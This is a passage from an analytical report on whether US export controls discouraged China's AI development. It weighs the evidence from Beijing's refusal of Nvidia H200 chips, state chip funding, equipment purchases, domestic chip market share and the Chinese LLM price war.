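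The fear of losing supply is more plausible. Brookings argues that Chinese officials learned from the H20 to expect Washington to change the rules again. If Chinese companies learned to build competitive models on the H200, the United States might block that chip too. The events of November 2026 make this fear look reasonable. Kok and colleagues report that bankers even stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance.

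But fear of a cut-off is also a reason to buy. A chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working after Washington changes its rules, so a government that expected a ban could have told its companies to take all 600,000 H200s at once. Beijing did the opposite. So its worry must be about something a stockpile can't solve, such as engineers who know only Nvidia's software. This makes the fear of dependence hard to separate from the long-run bet, and officials may not separate them either.

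This fear is modest evidence against discouragement, since a state that had given up on AI wouldn't care much who supplied the hardware. But it doesn't show escalation, because a cautious buyer avoids an unreliable supplier whether or not it is in a race.

### Bargaining

Beijing might be holding out for something better, such as access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips or a concession on trade. The H200 licences followed trade talks between the two governments. The arrangement also adds a 25% tariff that goes to the US Treasury, which Beijing may resent. Refusing the chips also suggests to Washington that its controls don't hurt much.

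There is little direct evidence for this explanation. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that chip controls were not a major topic when Trump met President Xi in May, although Greer had his own reasons to play the subject down. The July quotas apparently followed growing demand at home, and none of the reports mentions an American concession in return. If Beijing was bluffing, its companies undermined the bluff. One person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

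Even if Beijing refused the H200 as a bargaining tactic, that would be weak evidence of whether export controls had discouraged it or made it race harder. A government that wanted Blackwells so it could race faster would refuse the H200 to hold out for them, but so might one that cared only about tariffs and saw the chips as something to trade.

### Low priority for frontier models

Chinese officials may also care less than American ones about having the best model. Brookings suggests that they see spreading good models quickly through the economy as the way to succeed with AI, in which case being some months behind does little harm.

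The July quotas are evidence that Beijing hasn't given up on frontier models entirely, because they reserved scarce imports for training. Analysts described them to the South China Morning Post as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers improved their products (Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*). The block also doesn't fit a pure strategy of spreading AI, because running models in millions of shops and factories takes a great many inference chips.

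A weaker version, which is easier to believe, is that Beijing wants good models but wants independence in chips more, and adjusts the import quota when the shortage gets bad. If so, the state's effort on frontier models may always have been moderate, and an observer who expected more could mistake that for discouragement.

The evidence best fits the long-run bet, and the H20 reversal gave officials a good reason to make it. The refusals alone don't show how much those officials want to lead in AI.

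### Is the Chinese state racing to AGI?

American companies often describe their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all mental work. Before an observer can read Beijing's conduct as a sign that a shortage of chips has discouraged it from seeking AGI, they have to show that Beijing was seeking AGI in the first place.

ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate on this question in early 2025, between a believer who thinks China is racing to AGI and a sceptic who doubts it. The believer begins with the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body after its standing committee, which called in spring 2023 for the development of 通用人工智能. English-language reports often translate the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks without necessarily being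 as capable as a person.

The sceptic points to an article in the party newspaper People's Daily a couple of months later, which contrasted the term with specialised AI and described the technology as still in its early stages. The believer replies that hardly anyone could have used the phrase in the months after ChatGPT's release without thinking of human-level AI. The sceptic has the better evidence, because party media often clarify what the leadership meant. Still, officials may have liked a term that covered both general-purpose and human-level AI.

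Beijing's spending is easier to interpret than its statements. The industry ministry included 通用人工智能 in a funding round, but the projects aimed at data centres with 1,024 GPUs when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but that money also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. In 2023, regulators delayed the public release of Baidu's first chatbot for months while they finished their rules, which a government in a desperate hurry probably wouldn't have done.

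The best evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI comes from companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has called AGI his company's ultimate goal. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi. Sceptics answer that hardware firms such as Huawei got the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi, and that in his next annual report Li promised wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers but did not mention a national AGI project.

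They also disagree about why no Chinese company had built a cluster of 100,000 chips. The believer blames US export controls. The sceptic notes that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them across many small sites, and concludes that investors didn't believe in AGI enough to concentrate them. In setting the 2026 quotas, Beijing chose not to let its leading developers build several very large clusters with the chips in Hong Kong, which supports the sceptic's view of the state. The enormous investments by Tencent and Alibaba in 2026 weaken the sceptic's case about companies, although much of that money is for inference and cloud customers.

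ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic, especially about government policy, but warned that the answer could change. It suggested watching for a large concentration of resources along with a change of tone in public statements. Reserving imported H200s for training at chosen companies is a small step towards concentration. But it involves fewer than 200,000 chips and is far smaller than the state-led push that built China's nuclear weapons and first satellite, a comparison ChinaTalk also makes.

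### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

"AI Plus" (人工智能+), a programme that promotes the use of AI across the economy, best represents Beijing's stated priorities. It was already in the government's annual work report in 2024. It supports companies that use AI to advance scientific discovery, modernise industry or encourage consumer spending. Its target sectors include manufacturing, education and health care, and a related initiative, "AI + Manufacturing", focuses on factories.

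Kyle Chan of Brookings links China's emphasis on efficiency, adoption and robotics to a different view of the goal of AI development. He finds that people in China talk less often about AGI as a turning point in history, though Liang and Wu are among the exceptions. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is consistent with this, because policymakers made "embodied AI" (具身智能) a target industry, which covers robots, self-driving cars and other machines that act in the physical world.

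People who think China is racing to AGI can see its focus on robotics as another route there, because an AI system that learns by acting in the world might become more general than one trained mostly on text. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate makes a similar point about the governments of Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong, which have looked at brain-inspired AI and other alternatives to large language models. If the state is pursuing AGI this way, counting large training runs understates its effort. But China makes so many cars and machines that it has strong commercial reasons to want better robots, so its support for robotics is weak evidence of a race to AGI.

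Spreading AI is also a kind of race, and a shortage of chips can slow it. If the state were discouraged from this race, we would expect officials to lower their targets for AI Plus or stop funding it. Nothing in Beijing's recent conduct suggests that it is discouraged, and its plan to admit millions of RTX cards suggests the opposite.

### What a national response can mean

Beijing's quotas make it harder to say how China has responded to the US controls, because the quotas could be a reaction to American policy or ordinary industrial policy. ByteDance had a US licence for up to 100,000 H200s and had received about 10,000 by mid-August. Beijing directly caused most of that gap. If officials held back the chips because Washington had blocked the H20 in 2025, the US controls caused the gap indirectly. If officials would have protected Huawei anyway, the controls explain much less of it.

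Spending also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose officials press a company to switch to Chinese chips, and the same work then costs 50% more, including the engineers' pay for converting its software. The company can keep its compute constant and raise its budget by half, which looks like escalation, or keep its budget constant and get a third less compute, which looks like discouragement. Its ambitions may not have changed in either case.

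The best evidence about what companies want comes from purchases that Beijing isn't discouraging. The RTX orders are the closest thing to a recovery test so far, because US rules allowed the sales and Beijing had indicated that it would too. Orders worth $35 billion at list prices are hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest in AI. They may overstate demand, since companies that expect rationing tend to order more than they need. They also provide little evidence about frontier training, because the cards are much less powerful than the H200.

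Beijing's refusals are better evidence of its priorities than of its total effort. A government that had given up on leading in models but still wanted a chip industry would have refused the H200s, and so would one that planned to rejoin the race with its own chips in 2030. Once China had plenty of good domestic chips, the first would give most of them to AI Plus, while the second would build very large training clusters. For now, the only comparable decision is the one in July, when officials had a small number of better chips and chose to use them for training.

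## How much of the chip drive was already under way?

Beijing's refusal of Nvidia chips looks like a long-run bet on Chinese ones, which the government had already been making for years before October 2022. A new chip factory in China today may be a response to the US controls, or it may come from a plan officials approved in 2015 and would have carried out anyway. Older industrial policy is therefore a confound, because it would produce the same behaviour.

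### The plans before the controls

China's government called for self-sufficiency in chips as early as 2006, in a long-range plan for science and technology. "Made in China 2025", an industrial programme from 2015, added numerical targets and deadlines. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists some in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Chinese firms were to supply half the equipment for making older chips by 2020, and 30% of the equipment for more advanced chips (20 to 14 nanometres; smaller numbers mean newer generations) by 2025.

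The government also wanted Chinese factories to supply 70% of all the chips the country used by 2025. They managed about 30%.

A plan for AI followed in July 2017. The State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for 2030 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation and growing the core AI industry to more than 1 trillion yuan. The ambition to lead in AI is therefore also older than the controls.

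Much of the money for chips came through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The first round backed chip start-ups and research. By the second, the government was steering subsidies towards products for which China depended on foreign suppliers. eeNews Europe expected the third round to focus on chipmaking equipment, where the controls had hurt. Local governments set up another 15 funds worth about $25 billion.

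### Two claims that are partly compatible

FDD, which supports the controls, argues that they can't have caused the chip drive because the Big Fund and Made in China 2025 came first. But in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell think the controls clearly accelerated the drive and may be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not.

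FDD's evidence is about when the drive began, while Shivakumar and colleagues accept that the goal was old and focus mostly on how fast the drive went later. A government can start a programme in 2014 and double it after a shock in 2022, so the dates of the early plans refute the claim that the controls started the drive, but not the claim that they sped it up.

Allen takes a position between the two. He thinks US restrictions made Chinese leaders and companies want their own chip industry more, but doubts that the industry grew faster as a result, because the restrictions also cut Chinese firms off from foreign parts and advice. He points out that China came to dominate solar panels and did very well in electric cars without US export controls to provoke it. This is a good reason to doubt that controls are necessary for rapid progress, but it is weaker evidence about chips, which are much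 harder to make.

If the controls sped up the drive, Chinese spending, factory building or sales should have risen above their earlier trend after 2022.

### State funding

The Big Fund's second round was 47% larger than its first, and its third was 69% larger than its second. If the third had also been 47% larger than the round before it, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. The actual round was roughly 15% above that, which would be a small departure from the trend, though two earlier rounds are weak evidence of a trend.

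Even whether the third round was above or below the trend depends on the source. eeNews Europe gives the first round as 100 billion yuan, perhaps because it counts only the initial capital. By that figure, the second round doubled the first, and growth at the same rate would have brought the third to about 417 billion yuan, more than it actually was.

The timing of the rounds doesn't help much either, because they came five years apart and a third was due in 2024 with or without controls. Soon after October 2022, officials reportedly considered more than 1 trillion yuan in extra chip subsidies, but the plan was paused by January 2023, according to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, also by Allen. A US official told him that the industry was already getting more subsidies than it could use productively. If so, Beijing may have wanted to do more after 2022 but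 found few productive uses for the extra money.

The AI boom might explain a larger investment fund, though stockpiling can't. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first broad controls and gave governments a new reason to want AI chips.

### Purchases of chipmaking equipment

Equipment purchases provide a better test because the figures are annual and include other countries. They come from SEMI, the equipment suppliers' industry association. The table uses SEMI (2021), SEMI (2022) and SEMI (2023) for the earlier years, and Circuits Assembly and SEMI (2026) for 2024 and 2025. The amounts for China in 2019 and for both regions in 2023 are approximate because they are calculated from reported growth rates.

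| Year | China ($ billion) | Rest of the world ($ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13.5 | 46.3 | 23% |
| 2020 | 18.7 | 52.5 | 26% |
| 2021 | 29.6 | 73.0 | 29% |
| 2022 | 28.3 | 79.3 | 26% |
| 2023 | 36.7 | 69.8 | 34% |
| 2024 | 49.6 | 67.5 | 42% |
| 2025 | 49.3 | 85.8 | 36% |

China's purchases grew faster before the controls than after. They more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, then rose by 75% between 2022 and 2024. Someone looking only at China would conclude that the controls had slowed this growth.

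China's purchases did change after 2022 relative to other countries', although China's growth alone doesn't show it. In 2021, purchases rose by 58% in China, 55% in South Korea and 45% in Taiwan. Between 2022 and 2024, China's purchases surged while purchases outside China fell by 15%.

The AI boom does not explain this surge well. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its purchases fell by 16% in 2024 while China's rose by 35%. In 2025, AI demand pushed Taiwan's purchases up by 90%, while China's barely changed.

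Stockpiling explains the tool purchases much better. In July 2024, the heads of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, said that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to put to use what they had already bought. Allen infers that many of the machines had not yet been installed. A company that buys a tool in 2023 because it fears a ban in 2025 is buying earlier, and may not be planning to make more chips than before.

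If Chinese chipmakers had only been stockpiling, their purchases should have dropped once they had enough machines. In mid-2025 SEMI forecast a decline from the 2024 record, but purchases fell by only 0.5%. Chipmakers may have needed the machines, or the new US rules of December 2024 may have given them another reason to stockpile. The surge is good evidence that Chinese chipmakers responded to the controls, but only modest evidence that they expanded more than they would have without them.

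Figures for 2026 will be harder to interpret, because an increase in equipment sales in China could simply be part of a worldwide boom. EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026) reports that worldwide sales in the third quarter were 45% higher than a year earlier and links the rise to AI.

### Factories and toolmakers

There is less evidence on the capacity of foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. Shivakumar and colleagues report that China's capacity for older types of chip grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and now makes up about half the global total. A single growth rate for the whole period can't show whether anything changed in 2022.

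They also note that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 and link the fall to the controls. But the October rules applied for only the last 12 weeks of that year, and Covid lockdowns disrupted Chinese industry for much of it. Parts of the chip industry were already in trouble, with 3,470 Chinese chip companies closing in the first eight months of 2022, compared with 1,397 in all of 2020. Because 2022 was a bad year, any comparison that starts from it will make later growth look more impressive.

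Allen thinks China would probably have built many chip factories whatever the United States did. If he is right, the controls mainly redirected the chip drive, because firms that couldn't buy the most advanced tools bought older ones. The AI boom explains little of the growth in older chips, since AI processors need newer manufacturing methods. Growth in working factories would be better evidence than growth in tool purchases, because stockpiled tools don't add capacity until firms install them, but measuring it would require yearly figures.

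Research spending by Chinese toolmakers does not appear to have accelerated after 2022. Allen found from the accounts of the eight largest listed firms that their spending grew extremely fast from 2015, then somewhat more slowly after 2021. He suggests that the restrictions of 2018 to 2020 had already raised interest in Chinese tools about as far as it would go, while those of 2022 made foreign help harder to get. Alternatively, Chinese chipmakers may have needed fewer domestic machines because they were stockpiling foreign ones. The data fit both explanations and leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which may be spending heavily.

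Toolmakers were doing well again in 2026. ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary had 88% more orders on its books in late September than a year earlier, and another toolmaker, AMEC, had filled its delivery schedule into the first half of 2027. Yicai attributes the growth in orders to the building of AI computing capacity. It might equally reflect the controls, since Chinese chipmakers with free access to foreign tools would have placed more of these orders abroad.

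### The domestic share of AI chips

Chinese companies' share of AI chip sales has risen. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips for data centres in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and its share fell to 34%. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and had a 28% share. The next four Chinese firms had 19% between them. These figures come from the research firm IDC and were reported in ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

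IDC's comparison goes back only to 2025, so it can't show whether the trend changed in 2022. The fall it shows in Nvidia's share came after Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and Beijing discouraged companies from buying it after Washington agreed in July to allow sales again. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes the decline to both governments.

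A rising share also exaggerates the growth in domestic effort. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, while Huawei's rose by at most about 270,000. If Nvidia had shipped as many chips as the year before and everyone else had shipped what they actually did, Huawei's share would have been about 23% instead of 28%. IDC also counts chips rather than computing power, which overstates the position of companies that make weaker chips. Li (2026) shows in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic chipmakers' majority doesn't extend to the most demanding work.

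The AI boom can explain why Chinese firms sold more chips, but by itself it would have helped Nvidia at least as much. It raised their share of the Chinese market only because the US and Chinese governments had limited what Nvidia could sell. Companies also stockpiled H20s in early 2025, which probably inflated Nvidia's sales that spring and makes the later drop look steeper.

### Why there is no clean "before"

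All these comparisons use the years before October 2022 as a baseline for China without US controls. That baseline is sound only if China neither faced controls nor expected them at the time, but just before 2022 it already faced or expected them.

In April 2018, the United States barred ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying American chips because the company had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. ZTE stopped production and within months was close to bankruptcy. President Trump rescued the company after President Xi asked him to. A newspaper run by China's science ministry then published a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, seven of them in semiconductors.

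In 2019, Washington cut Huawei off from American technology and persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for SMIC's most advanced lithography machine. In 2020, it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips, and that December it put SMIC on the Entity List. In July 2020, China's State Council exempted some chip companies from profit tax for up to ten years. Three scholars whom Allen cites write that it instructed local governments to "do everything in their power" for the industry. A senior US official told Allen that China's effort to remove American technology had been at eleven on a scale of one to ten even before October 2022.

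Some companies acted before they faced significant controls. YMTC, a maker of memory chips, began replacing its American suppliers in 2019. The work occupied more than 800 people full-time at YMTC and its suppliers.

US restrictions before 2022 affect each of the tests above. The Big Fund's second round came a year after the ZTE case, so only the first round shows what Beijing spent before it feared a cut-off. Equipment purchases in 2020 and 2021 probably included some stockpiling. If part of China's response came before 2022, comparing the years before and after will understate the importance of US restrictions as a whole. The comparison may still give a fair idea of what the 2022 controls added to the earlier ones.

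FDD says US chip controls began to take shape only after 2019. Dating them that late makes China's chip drive look more independent of US policy than it was. The documents from 2014 and 2015 support FDD because they came before the US acted against ZTE, but the sums from 2019 onwards are evidence for both sides.

Starting the comparison before 2018 would avoid this problem but create others, because China's chip industry was much smaller then and grew quickly from a low base. Official statements can't replace the comparison, because officials stopped discussing Made in China 2025 openly after foreign governments objected to it, and their silence didn't necessarily mean they had become less ambitious. The five-year plans do show a change of tone. Paul Triolo, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), finds the latest plan far more concerned with self-reliance than the previous one, which officials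 drafted before the 2022 controls.

### Customers for Chinese suppliers

Subsidies can pay for a factory without creating demand for its products. For decades, the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but most preferred foreign ones because they were better. Chinese toolmakers had an especially hard time because they couldn't improve their machines without experience in working factories, and the factories didn't want machines worse than the ones they had.

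Shivakumar and colleagues argue that the controls broke this pattern by making foreign supply unreliable. An American chip executive similarly told Allen that Beijing hardly needed a policy against American chips because Washington's actions were frightening enough.

An invented example shows how subsidies and the fear of a cut-off can work together. Suppose a cloud company would gain 50 by building its services on Nvidia chips, or 10 by using Huawei's. If it chooses Nvidia and Washington cuts off the supply, it loses 30 because it has to rewrite its software. With a 30% chance of a cut-off, Nvidia is worth 26 on average (0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 30), so the company still chooses it. A subsidy of 20 would raise the value of Huawei's chips to 30, which is enough to persuade a company that sees a 30% risk but not one that trusts its Nvidia supply.

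In this example, the switch required both the subsidy and the fear, so it would make no sense to ask what percentage of it was due to older industrial policy. FDD could truthfully say that the subsidy came first, though its critics could reply, also truthfully, that nothing happened until the controls arrived.

Sales of chipmaking tools fit this account fairly well. After years of subsidies, Chinese toolmakers still had only about 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls. Shivakumar and colleagues say the toolmakers' share then rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, beating the 30% target in Made in China 2025. But that target was for equipment to make 20 to 14 nanometre chips, and Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the gains probably came from tools for making older chips.

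The size of the increase also depends on the measure. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (Lee, September 2026) reported that Chinese tools made up 35% of installations but only about 23% of spending. Allen's figure for 2023, also based on spending, was 9.6%. The share of spending therefore seems to have more than doubled in about three years, which is a smaller increase than a jump from 10% to 35%.

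Chinese suppliers' share was still low a year after the October 2022 rules, which makes it harder to credit the rules alone for the later rise. A slow response is plausible, because factories can take up to two years to test a new tool and were stockpiling foreign machines in the meantime. But Chinese tools were also improving, and Lee mentions a worldwide equipment shortage that would have sent some buyers to Chinese suppliers anyway.

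*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, makes the stronger claim that the controls "turbocharged" the move away from American tools. Two equipment companies, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the report. Applied Materials sells a lot in China, so it has an interest in looser rules. Some of the customers it lost went to Japanese or European suppliers, so moving away from American tools does not always mean buying Chinese ones.

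The controls took much longer to guarantee customers for Chinese AI chips. More than two years after the first controls, Chinese companies were still rushing to buy the H20, even though they had good reason to fear being cut off. Huawei's home market became much safer only after Washington blocked the H20 and Beijing then refused to let it back in.

The Chinese state can also create customers for domestic technology without US export controls. In 2019 the Communist Party's Central Office ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to replace foreign technology within three years. According to Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Huawei was preparing to supply them but couldn't meet the demand after the 2020 US restrictions cut it off from TSMC.

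The controls probably did more to win customers for Chinese suppliers than to increase state funding, which was already large and shows no clear change in trend. The case for this is strongest for chipmaking tools. For AI chips, Beijing's own import decisions explain much of the shift to Chinese suppliers, and we can't tell how many of those decisions it would have made without the US controls.

The November 2026 rule is sending more business to Chinese suppliers. Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame, which design AI chips but don't make them, have all said they work with domestic manufacturers. They said so as investors were selling chip designers' shares, so the companies had reason to sound confident. An industry analyst quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) warned that even firms with plenty of orders may not know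 when they can get manufacturing capacity. SMIC's factories are nearly full, so many of its new customers will have to wait for now.

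## Could the price war or the slow economy explain the same behaviour?

At least two prominent Chinese start-ups have stopped training large models since 2022, while the biggest Chinese companies are buying far more compute. Export controls could have caused both changes by discouraging the weakest developers and alarming the rest. But Chinese developers have been fighting a price war since May 2024, and China's economy has been slow since 2022. Either could also lead some companies to stop training large models and others to spend more on compute.

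### Prices since May 2024

Developers charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and usually charge more for the tokens a model returns (output) than for those customers send it (input). In early May 2024, DeepSeek launched its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, far less than its larger rivals charged.

ByteDance followed on 15 May by pricing its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens. CDO Magazine reports that this was 99% below the industry average for business customers. On 21 May, Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5, and four hours later Baidu made two of its models free, according to KrASIA. Caixin Global (2024) credits ByteDance with starting the price war, perhaps because DeepSeek was still small and little known.

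A price war like this one would probably have happened without export controls. Fortune (2024) notes that Chinese companies often slash prices to win market share, and that Alibaba, Tencent and JD were already doing so in cloud computing. But the controls may have made the price war fiercer. If no developer can buy much more compute than the others, their models may stay similar, and companies with similar products tend to compete on price. In June 2026, Bank of America analysts found only limited gaps in capability between Chinese models, but those gaps could be small for other reasons, such as developers releasing their models openly.

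The same analysts were commenting on a new round of price cuts. DeepSeek started it in May 2026 with a permanent 75% discount on access to its V4 models (Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). The phone and car maker Xiaomi then cut the price of one of its AI models by 99%. Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70%, and MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 series (Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*).

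DeepSeek's prices have since gone up and partly come down again. The table shows its off-peak prices per million output tokens. The first figure is inferred from a 75% discount that brought the price down to 6 yuan.

| Period in 2026 | V4-Pro (yuan) | Flash, the cheaper model (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the May discount | About 24 | – |
| Early August | 6 | 2 |
| From 17 August | 13.5 | 4.5 |
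| From mid-September | 4 | 4 |

The figures for early August come from *DeepSeek to increase prices for AI services* (Zhang, 2026). Customers pay double at busy times on weekdays. The numbers in *DeepSeek不再白菜价？* (刘, 2026) show that headlines about August rises of up to 11 times compared the new peak price for one kind of input with the old standard price. The off-peak output price of V4-Pro rose to 2.25 times its previous level but remained well below the price before May.

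In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, cut its prices, and began sending requests for V4-Pro to the new model at the lower rate. Customers who used V4-Pro in early August now pay a third less for output, but for a different model. Those who used Flash pay twice as much for output, while their off-peak input prices are back where they were (刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek宣布降价！最高降幅60%*). The output price is now $0.60 off-peak and $1.20 at peak, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

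Other developers have also raised prices. TMTPost's *涨价的智谱 vs 降价的DeepSeek* describes how developers responded differently to high compute costs, with Zhipu raising prices to stay in business while DeepSeek cut them to attract users. Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, reports that by August leading developers were planning higher prices and new commercial licences. So the price war has eased since the summer but hasn't ended.

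### Why prices rose in 2026

Compute has become more expensive in China. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu raised some of their cloud prices by more than 30% in 2026, according to Economic Daily's *算力涨价，还会涨多久？* (2026). The state newspaper attributes the increases to surging demand and to shortages of advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20% to 50% within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), and that Cambricon and smaller chipmakers also raised prices. US controls contribute to these shortages, but high-bandwidth memory is expensive worldwide.

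People in the industry told Economic Daily that models became more expensive mainly because of compute costs. DeepSeek's accounts suggest a slightly different explanation. Its gross margin on selling access to its models (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) was reportedly 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Price of Intelligence* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, aims to recover the cost of equipment in ten months, even though the equipment lasts about five years. Revenue is then about six times the cost of the equipment used up, giving a margin of 83.3%.

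With that margin, DeepSeek didn't need to charge more in August to cover its serving costs. It probably had too few chips to serve everyone at busy times and used prices to limit and spread out demand. DeepSeek gave a similar reason when it introduced peak prices in the summer, citing "better distribution of resources" and more stable service.

A price war pushes prices down, while a shortage of chips pushes them up. Stable prices could therefore mean that neither is happening or that both are. How much compute each developer has, and whether it turns customers away, would be better evidence of a shortage than prices are.

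### How falling prices can look like either response

The 82.9% margin leaves out research, salaries and the cost of training the model. A developer has to recover those costs from everything it sells before the model goes out of date, which makes price cuts much harder on small developers.

Suppose a start-up expects to sell 10 trillion tokens over a model's lifetime and earn 10 yuan per million after direct costs. It would earn 100 million yuan in total, enough to justify spending 50 million on training. If a price war cuts earnings to 1 yuan per million, the start-up would earn only 10 million and have no reason to train the model. A platform company that sells 20 times as many tokens would still earn 200 million at the lower rate, so it would still train its model.

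Now suppose there is no price war, but export controls triple the cost of training to 150 million yuan. The start-up still expects to take in 100 million, so it drops out, this time because training would cost more than it would bring in. The platform company still carries on. An observer who saw only which company had stopped training couldn't tell whether the price war or the controls had caused it.

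Cheap models also increase demand for chips. If a developer cuts its prices by 75% and its customers use six times as many tokens, its revenue rises by half but it needs six times the compute. Even if better software doubles the output of each chip, the developer needs three times as many chips. Its capital expenditure will rise sharply, which may look like escalation even if its managers aren't responding to the United States.

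AI use in China grew from 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Economic Daily. The price cuts of 2024 must have helped, but so did better models and AI agents, which use many more tokens per task than chatbots do. The 40% rise in early 2026 came before the new round of price cuts in May.

Most of this demand is for inference, so it explains spending on inference chips better than spending on larger training runs. A developer that buys chips to serve low-priced requests may well have less money and compute left for training. Large training runs are therefore better evidence of escalation than total spending.

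The price war began in May 2024, so it can't explain anything that happened earlier. By then 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor and computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, had stockpiled Nvidia chips because it expected a US ban, according to Fortune (2024). It had also obtained H100s from Alibaba, one of its investors.

### Two start-ups that left

01.AI began to withdraw from training very large models in mid-December 2024. Longport reports that it set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business and that most of its training and infrastructure staff became Alibaba employees. 01.AI planned to keep training models, but none larger than its existing flagship, Yi-Lightning.

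Lee gave money as the reason for the withdrawal. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, he says that only tech giants can afford to train the largest models and that a start-up cannot survive by buying more GPUs. 01.AI's 2024 revenue was a little over 100 million yuan ($14 million). Two months before the withdrawal, he had told TMTPost (2024) that chips and financing would not be a problem for China's six leading model start-ups if they had enough talent and determination. But he expected the high cost of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, to reduce the number of companies doing it.

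Lee mentioned technology restrictions only as a reason for China to keep training large models. He could easily have blamed a foreign government for his company's retreat, so the fact that he didn't is some evidence that the restrictions didn't cause it. But he also had reasons to play down other problems, because he was trying to reassure customers and investors amid rumours that the company was short of money and about to be sold.

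A shortage of money is also hard to separate from a shortage of chips. Training is expensive partly because compute is expensive, and the controls raise its price in China. Lee said that 01.AI owned no GPUs and trained its models through cloud services. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier stockpile, unless another company had owned the chips or 01.AI had since disposed of them. Either way, 01.AI was paying cloud prices that reflected any shortage.

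American start-ups made similar moves without facing any chip controls. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI in March 2024, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI that August. Training costs were therefore high enough to push start-ups out even in a country with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips. The controls may have made 01.AI withdraw sooner, but it might well have withdrawn without them.

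DeepSeek's success can't explain this first withdrawal, because 01.AI began reorganising before DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. It does explain the next one, in which 01.AI, according to The Decoder, stopped training its own large language models and built its products on DeepSeek's after Chinese executives began asking for DeepSeek's models in late January.

Baichuan, another of the start-ups, announced on 10 April 2025 that it would concentrate on medical AI. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) describes the move as an attempt to survive in an industry that DeepSeek had transformed. The loss of Nvidia's H20 was probably not a cause, because Nvidia first disclosed on 15 April that Washington had blocked the chip.

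Baichuan may have been discouraged, meaning that its chance of winning had fallen and it chose to compete less. But the rival that discouraged it was Chinese and faced the same US controls, so Baichuan's retreat is poor evidence that the controls persuade Chinese companies to give up on catching American ones. Wang's decision also fits redirection, since a company that can use a good free model has less need to train its own.

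Neither retreat necessarily reduced China's total effort. The 01.AI researchers who joined Alibaba moved to a company with more money and more chips, and Lee said that those who still dreamed of AGI were welcome to go. The number of start-ups training large models fell, but many of the same people were still doing the work.

### Three start-ups that stayed

Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot went through the same price war under the same controls and kept training large models. Zhipu and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot raised about $500 million from private investors around the same time.

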